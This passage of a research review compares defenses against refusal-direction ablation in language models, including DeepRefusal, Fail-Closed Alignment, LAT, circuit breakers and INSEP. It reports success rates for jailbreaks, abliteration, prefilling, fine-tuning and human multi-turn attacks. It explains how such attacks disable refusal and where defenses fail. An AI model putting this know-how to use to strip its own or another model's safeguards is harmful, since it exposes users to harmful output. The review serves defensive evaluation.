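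Removing directions gave less uniform results. The researchers took requests from all 11 categories, used only those that each model normally refused, and counted how many it stopped refusing after they removed a direction. For most directions computed from a single category, this was fewer than a quarter of the requests. For a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, it was 70% to 87%, depending on the model. So one direction can still account for most refusals if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough. ReFAT's prompts are fairly varied in topic, since they come from the circuit breaker data.

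### Why removing one direction can be enough

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that extra refusal directions don't make a model robust unless they still produce refusals when one is missing. When they removed the difference-in-means direction from four ordinary chat models, the ASR on plain harmful requests rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. They also found that six jailbreaks all weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

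This fits with the existence of concept cones. Removing any direction in a cone disables refusal, so a larger cone gives an attacker more directions to target. A model with real backup mechanisms would keep refusing after losing any one direction. Newer models don't reliably have such backups either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder.

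### How LAT changes the encoding of refusal

LAT perturbs activations in many directions, but *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that it made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2-7B-chat. The paper compared the original model, which had ordinary safety training, with versions trained on untargeted perturbations of either the embeddings or the fourth layer (LAT). For each model, it computed the differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless prompts. The two main components accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences for LAT, 54% for the original and 49% for embedding training.

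They then removed a refusal direction from each model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused, so a higher percentage is safer.

| Source of the removed direction | Original model | Embedding training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model under attack | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| The original model | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| The LAT model | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

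Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. The evidence is weak when LAT is compared with ordinary safety training, because the 95% confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. The rest of the table shows more clearly that the LAT model refused more often than the other two when the same direction was removed from each, but that removing the LAT model's direction reduced refusals the most in all three. LAT seems to have made refusal slightly more robust but also easier to locate precisely. The study covers only one model and the untargeted form of LAT.

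### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues developed the closest successor to ReFAT. Their 2025 paper, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random places during training. At layer $l$ and token position $t$, the activation becomes

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat r\, \hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With their preferred $p$ of 0.5, a given position at a given layer loses the direction a quarter of the time. The positions include those of the answer, so the model also has to recover its refusal partway through a reply.

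The second ingredient targets prefilling. In some training examples, the answer starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then turns into a refusal. This teaches the model to stop even after it has started to comply.

These are the results on Llama-3-8B. "Prefix training" means refusal training with the same data and harmful prefixes but without removing the direction. CodeAttack presents a harmful request as a programming task.

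| | Original | Prefix training | Circuit breakers | LAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, ASR | 87.1 | 46.7 | 45.7 | 49.2 | 0.2 |
| GCG, ASR | 24.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Removal of the model's own direction, ASR | 92.5 | 77.7 | 1.2 | 91.0 | 0.2 |
| Removal of the original model's direction, ASR | 92.5 | 76.6 | 48.0 | 87.5 | 0.4 |
| Prefilling, ASR | 86.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
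| MT-Bench | 6.89 | 6.28 | 6.79 | 6.52 | 5.94 |

The comparison with prefix training shows that random removal accounts for nearly all the protection against losing the direction and most of the protection against CodeAttack. Models trained with circuit breakers resisted attacks that used their own refusal direction, but not attacks that used the original model's. The LAT model in the previous table showed the reverse pattern, so a fair test of a defense needs to include attacks with both directions.

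DeepRefusal did less well elsewhere. On Llama-2-7B, removing the model's own refusal direction still gave an ASR of 36.9%. On Mistral-7B, CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal and 15.4% against circuit breakers. Xie and colleagues tested CAT only on Llama-2, where DeepRefusal had a lower ASR than CAT on both GCG (6% vs. 14%) and CodeAttack (0% vs. 4.4%).

DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score more than any other defense in the table. The paper reports a much larger loss from circuit breakers, a fall from 75.4 to 42.8 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but this is probably a copying error. The MMLU and GSM8K scores listed for circuit breakers on Llama-3 match those listed for Mistral to two decimal places, and they are close to the original Mistral's scores.

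### One fixed direction or a moving one?

Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during DeepRefusal training, but found it unstable, and adding or removing it often failed to control refusal. Llama-3 trained with recomputed directions had an attack success rate of 75.8% when the direction was removed, compared with 0.2% when trained with the fixed direction.

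This result doesn't carry over directly to ReFAT. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 10.4% under RFA for their own Llama-3 model trained with moving directions. The variant that Xie and colleagues tested also failed against prefilling, with an ASR of 76.2%. Training on harmful prefixes should have protected it against prefilling whichever direction the method removed, as it did for another variant that used a different direction at each layer. Something else may have gone wrong in Xie and colleagues' run with moving directions.

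Training with a fixed direction also seems to protect partly against attacks that use other directions. Xie and colleagues attacked their Llama-3 model with a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one and with a representationally independent one, both built with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. These attacks succeeded 90.6% and 46.8% of the time on the original model and never on the DeepRefusal version. Coalson and Hong got a less favorable result when they tested DeepRefusal on the same base model. Removing the difference-in-means direction succeeded 16.0% of the time, and removing a direction found by gradient search succeeded 37.5% of the time.

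### Fail-Closed Alignment

Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-closed" for systems that deny access when a part breaks. They want a model that refuses by default when it loses part of its refusal mechanism. Their method trains the model to rebuild that mechanism ten times, each time without anything it relied on before.

Each round begins with a gradient search for a direction that disables refusal in the current model. The method adds this direction to those from earlier rounds and computes a matrix $Q_k$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all $k$ of them. It then removes the whole set from the activations of harmful prompts, at every layer and position:

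$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

With this removed, the model is trained to refuse 5,000 harmful requests from the circuit breaker data. Nothing is removed on harmless requests, where a penalty keeps the model's output close to the original model's. The training targets are the model's own earlier answers, because prewritten ones could teach it a different style. On Gemma-2-2B, prewritten answers led to a clearly higher attack success rate and more refusals of harmless requests.

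When training on Llama-3-8B removed the full set of refusal directions, taking away all ten afterward raised the ASR only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction in each training round, the same test raised it to 97%. That model had learned several refusal directions, but they couldn't replace each other.

The 1% is less impressive than it looks because the tenth round trains the model to refuse with exactly those ten directions removed. A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction and remove it, which gave an ASR of 17.0% on Llama-3-8B. The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so the model probably has fewer than ten working backup directions.

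The main comparison covers five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages, in percent except for MT-Bench. The first column averages over six jailbreaks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The removal column averages over two kinds of refusal direction and covers only four of the models.

| | Six jailbreaks, ASR | PAIR alone, ASR | Removal of a direction, ASR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
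|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 1.64 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 88.5 | 6.3 |
| LAT | 2.08 | 9.3 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.25 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 76.9 | 5.8 |
| CAT | 4.53 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 70.5 | 5.6 |
| Prefix training | 11.11 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 77.8 | 4.9 |

Over all six jailbreaks, the difference between Fail-Closed Alignment and LAT is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), while its differences from the other three are. Fail-Closed Alignment did much better than LAT on PAIR but worse on FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request. FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B with Fail-Closed Alignment and never with LAT.

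The advantage on harmless requests is larger and comes mostly from XSTest requests that sound dangerous. Fail-Closed models answered about 80% of these, compared with 61% for LAT models. Training on 200 other XSTest requests may have helped the Fail-Closed models. Coalson and Hong also tested each round's model against five of the six jailbreaks to choose which one to keep, but used the other defenses as released or with recommended settings. They left ReFAT out because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results, so the table is better evidence for the general approach than for ReFAT itself.

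CAT's low ASR when the refusal direction is removed is surprising, because CAT doesn't target that direction in training. Over-refusal may explain some of it. On Llama-3-8B, the CAT model answered only 18% of the XSTest requests, and removing one signal weakens refusal less in a model that refuses anything suspicious.

Learning to refuse without a direction doesn't necessarily protect against prefilling. Fail-Closed Alignment doesn't train on harmful prefixes, and prefilling succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on its Llama-3-8B model. When Xie and colleagues left the prefixes out of DeepRefusal, prefilling succeeded at almost the same rate, 83.7%. ReFAT doesn't train on harmful prefixes either.

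The extra rounds require more compute, although each update needs only about two forward and two backward passes. Using a quarter of the data on Gemma-2-2B raised the average ASR only from 1.1% to 2.2%. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal had a lower average ASR than the Fail-Closed version (0.7% against 1.9%). However, it answered only 65% of harmless requests, while the Fail-Closed version answered nearly all of them.

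### Defenses that don't train on ablation

Varying the wording of refusals may also help. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on refusals with up to 16 different first words. In the experiment, greater variety spread refusal over more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective. Labunets considers this unlikely to be a complete defense.

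*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) builds a false signal into the model's weights without fine-tuning. The signal appears on harmful prompts, so an attacker who computes the refusal direction finds the decoy and removes that instead. The protection depends on the attacker not noticing the decoy. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), an attack that re-estimates the direction brings the success rate back up to 65%.

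## Independent tests and adaptive attacks (July 2024 to November 2026)

An attacker who knows how a defense works can keep changing the attack until it succeeds, while the released model stays the same. Tests with older attacks only show how the defense handles attackers who haven't adapted to it. Testers also need adaptive attacks, which they design or optimize against that particular defense.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks had repeatedly broken published defenses for image classifiers. They argue that tests of language model defenses had mostly gone back to fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or to generic attacks such as GCG run with little compute. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than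 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues included circuit breakers among the 12 defenses they tested, but not R2D2, CAT, LAT or ReFAT. An attack that used reinforcement learning to improve its prompts succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The attack works through text alone, so it is relevant to hosted chatbots as well as models with public weights. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large compute budget to find out whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so circuit breakers may still increase the compute an attack needs.

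They also class circuit breakers as training against existing attacks, which is inaccurate because the method trains on harmful text, not attack prompts. Their more general point, which applies better to the other methods, is that adversarial training in image classification gave real robustness only when it optimized the perturbations during training, and only against the kinds of attack it optimized. R2D2, CAT and LAT all optimize perturbations during training, but ReFAT doesn't.

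A defense that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's activations, and its developers reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG modified to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) modified GCG differently, partly by making it suppress the refusal direction. This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B, and 53.4% in the strongest setting.

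### Circuit breakers and optimized embeddings

The first published break of circuit breakers came in July 2024, a month after the method itself. Zou and colleagues had reported low success rates for an attack that optimizes the input embeddings directly instead of choosing words. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious. In other areas of machine learning, attacks of this kind succeed every time if nothing limits the size of the perturbation. A low success rate therefore suggests that the attack was weak. They improved the attack and reran the test on both released models, with these results (ASR in percent):

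| | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimization | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Better optimization and 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The last row uses an easier standard for the attacker, since one harmful answer out of 20 counted as a success. But better optimization alone had already raised the ASR above 50% on both models. Schwinn and Geisler also checked 20 of the successful answers by hand and found that the judge model had wrongly marked only one as harmful. Other answers to the same request were harmful, so the mistake didn't change the result.

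The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers. The result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand this attack, but it doesn't show that they are worse than other defenses. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models because it requires access to the model's internals, and they recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

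### Human attackers

People can also adapt to a defense without any access to its internals. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at Scale AI attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes each and no limit on the number of messages. Human reviewers and a judge model then checked the successes.

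Three of the defenses had public weights: circuit breakers, LAT and a form of refusal training called DeRTa. Against these, the human ASR was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined ASR of six automated attacks, even though a request counted as broken if any of the six worked. The fourth was Cygnet, a closed model from the circuit breaker paper, which had reported a 0% ASR for it under automated attacks. People broke it 70.4% of the time. They also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the public circuit breaker model, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better, which shows that automated tests can rank two defenses in the wrong order.

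A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against LAT. These times are hard to interpret because they exclude failed attempts and because Li and colleagues didn't test an undefended model. The testers' skill may also have varied between defenses. The human and automated attacks aren't directly comparable, since people could send several messages and the automated attacks only one.

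The extra messages seem to have mattered, since about 92% of the successful attacks used more than one. In a long conversation, no single message has to look harmful. Circuit breakers should in principle cope with this, because they respond to harmful content in the answer, but they didn't stop the testers. ReFAT, which came out a month after this study, may have the same weakness, since its harmful training examples are single requests.

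### Retests of LAT and the problem of reproducing ReFAT

Coalson and Hong gave LAT a partly adaptive test when they compared it with Fail-Closed Alignment. They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against every defended model but didn't redesign the attacks for each defense. LAT did well overall. Its weakest result was on Gemma-2-9B, where PAIR had an attack success rate of 17.5%. Over-refusal probably explains some of LAT's robustness. On Llama-2-7B, the LAT model answered only 10% of the XSTest requests, while the undefended model answered 72%.

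They left ReFAT out because they couldn't reproduce its results and it has no official implementation. The ReFAT paper is ambiguous about how training removes the refusal direction, which may have been one obstacle. The evidence for ReFAT therefore still comes mainly from its developers, though a failed reproduction doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

### The INSEP benchmark

In November 2026, researchers at J.P. Morgan published a direct comparison of ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also introduces a defense that fine-tunes a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. An attacker who compares the two sets of prompts then finds little to remove. The benchmark covers seven defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each defense three times on each model,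 with different random seeds.

Four of the five attacks permanently edit the model's weights to disable refusal, a practice called abliteration. The first removes the difference-in-means direction. The second, affine editing, removes the same direction but adds an offset. The third removes several directions, and the fourth, an automated tool called Heretic, searches for the settings that work best. The fifth attack is prefilling. A classifier scored the harm in the answers from 0 to 1, so lower is safer. The table gives averages over the eight models.

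| | Undefended | ReFAT | Circuit breakers | LAT | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.455 | 0.643 | 0.281 | 0.436 | 0.080 |
| Affine editing | 0.462 | 0.563 | 0.286 | 0.043 | 0.104 |
| Several directions | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.242 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Heretic | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.081 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.503 | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| Average harm | 0.499 | 0.586 | 0.308 | 0.225 | 0.083 |

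ReFAT did worse than no defense on every attack except Heretic. Its result against ordinary removal is the most surprising, because ReFAT trains models to withstand almost the same attack.

Low harm can also mean that a model has stopped being useful. On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT reduced average harm to 0.003, but the model refused nearly 87% of harmless requests. Circuit breakers had an average harm of 0.011 on Mistral-7B, where only 62% of the answers were coherent. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with usefulness in a composite score:

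$$\text{Composite} = (1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The score uses the lower of the two, so a model that refuses everything scores low even if its refusals are fluent. The last factor lowers the score if the model has lost knowledge, as measured by the MMLU exam. For LAT on Llama-3.2-1B, the three factors are 0.997, 0.132 and 0.66, which gives a composite of 0.087.

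### Average and worst-case scores

The ranking depends on whether this formula uses the average harm across the five attacks or the harm from the most effective one. The last two rows of the table show the number of models on which each defense scored higher than no defense.

| | Undefended | ReFAT | Circuit breakers | LAT | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, average harm | 0.469 | 0.391 | 0.563 | 0.517 | 0.799 |
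| Composite, worst attack | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.323 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| Better than undefended, average harm | – | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Better than undefended, worst attack | – | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Measured by average harm, ReFAT ranks last and scores below the undefended model on five of the eight models. Measured by the worst attack, it scores slightly higher than LAT and beats the undefended model on seven of the eight, though by only 0.002 on Qwen2.5-7B.

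Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, is an example. On the undefended version, ordinary removal scored only 0.097, while Heretic scored 0.840. With ReFAT, ordinary removal scored 0.819 and Heretic 0.735. ReFAT therefore looks much worse than no defense on average, but an attacker who picks the better method does about equally well with or without it. The worst case is the better guide to what a determined attacker can achieve. The average still matters because simple attacks take less time, and Heretic took 4 to 21 times as long to run as ordinary removal.

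Averaging across attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 versions of each of five defenses on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best version of circuit breakers reached a composite of 0.763, up from 0.459 with the default settings. Four of the five attacks did almost no harm against this version, but ordinary removal still scored 0.824. Using that score in the formula instead of the average gives a worst-case composite of about 0.16, compared with about 0.19 for the undefended model in the same experiment.

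### How much does the benchmark show about ReFAT?

Brugere and colleagues had no official ReFAT code, so their benchmark tested a version they rebuilt from the paper. They kept most of the published settings but trained on harmful requests from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca, instead of the circuit breaker and XSTest data that Yu and colleagues had used.

The prefilling results suggest that this reconstruction damaged the models' existing safety training. On Qwen2.5-7B, prefilling scored 0.101 on the undefended model and 0.532 with ReFAT. ReFAT doesn't train on prefilled answers, which could explain a lack of protection but not a fivefold increase in the score. Adding training on prefilled answers reduced the score to 0.199, still about twice that of the undefended model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's compliant answers may have weakened the original safety training, or the reconstruction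 may differ from ReFAT in some other way. Yu and colleagues never tested prefilling, so the original ReFAT might have the same problem.

Chance and poor settings are less likely explanations. The three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar composite scores, and the best of the 100 tuned versions of ReFAT reached only 0.398, compared with 0.503 for the undefended model. The tuning varied settings such as the probability of removal and the share of layers affected, but not the training data.

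The attacks also differ from those in ReFAT's own tests. Brugere and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction on each defended model before removing it. Yu and colleagues don't specify in their main text whether their RFA test did this or reused the original model's direction. The choice made a large difference when Xie and colleagues tested circuit breakers.

The benchmark didn't include the prompt-based attacks GCG and PAIR, or the model Llama-3-8B, so it doesn't contradict the finding that ReFAT makes those attacks less effective. Its results are mainly evidence against relying on ReFAT to protect a model whose weights are public.

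Some of the other defenses may have been at a disadvantage too. The listed settings for LAT perturb layers as deep as 30, and those for circuit breakers act on layers 10 and 20. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so these settings can't apply to it unchanged. LAT's extreme over-refusal on that model may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves on the larger models it was developed for.

INSEP's lead also calls for caution, because the prompts that the attacker used to find the refusal direction came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training data. When the researchers used a different collection on Llama-3.2-1B, harm stayed low, at 0.033 compared with 0.489 without a defense. But they didn't test an attacker who uses gradient search to find a new direction in the defended model. This kind of attack had worked better against DeepRefusal than removing the ordinary direction.

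Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune it on harmful examples. After 100 steps of this on Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.727 for the undefended model, 0.705 with circuit breakers, 0.717 with INSEP, 0.769 with ReFAT and 0.790 with LAT. None of the four defenses offered meaningful protection against this fine-tuning.
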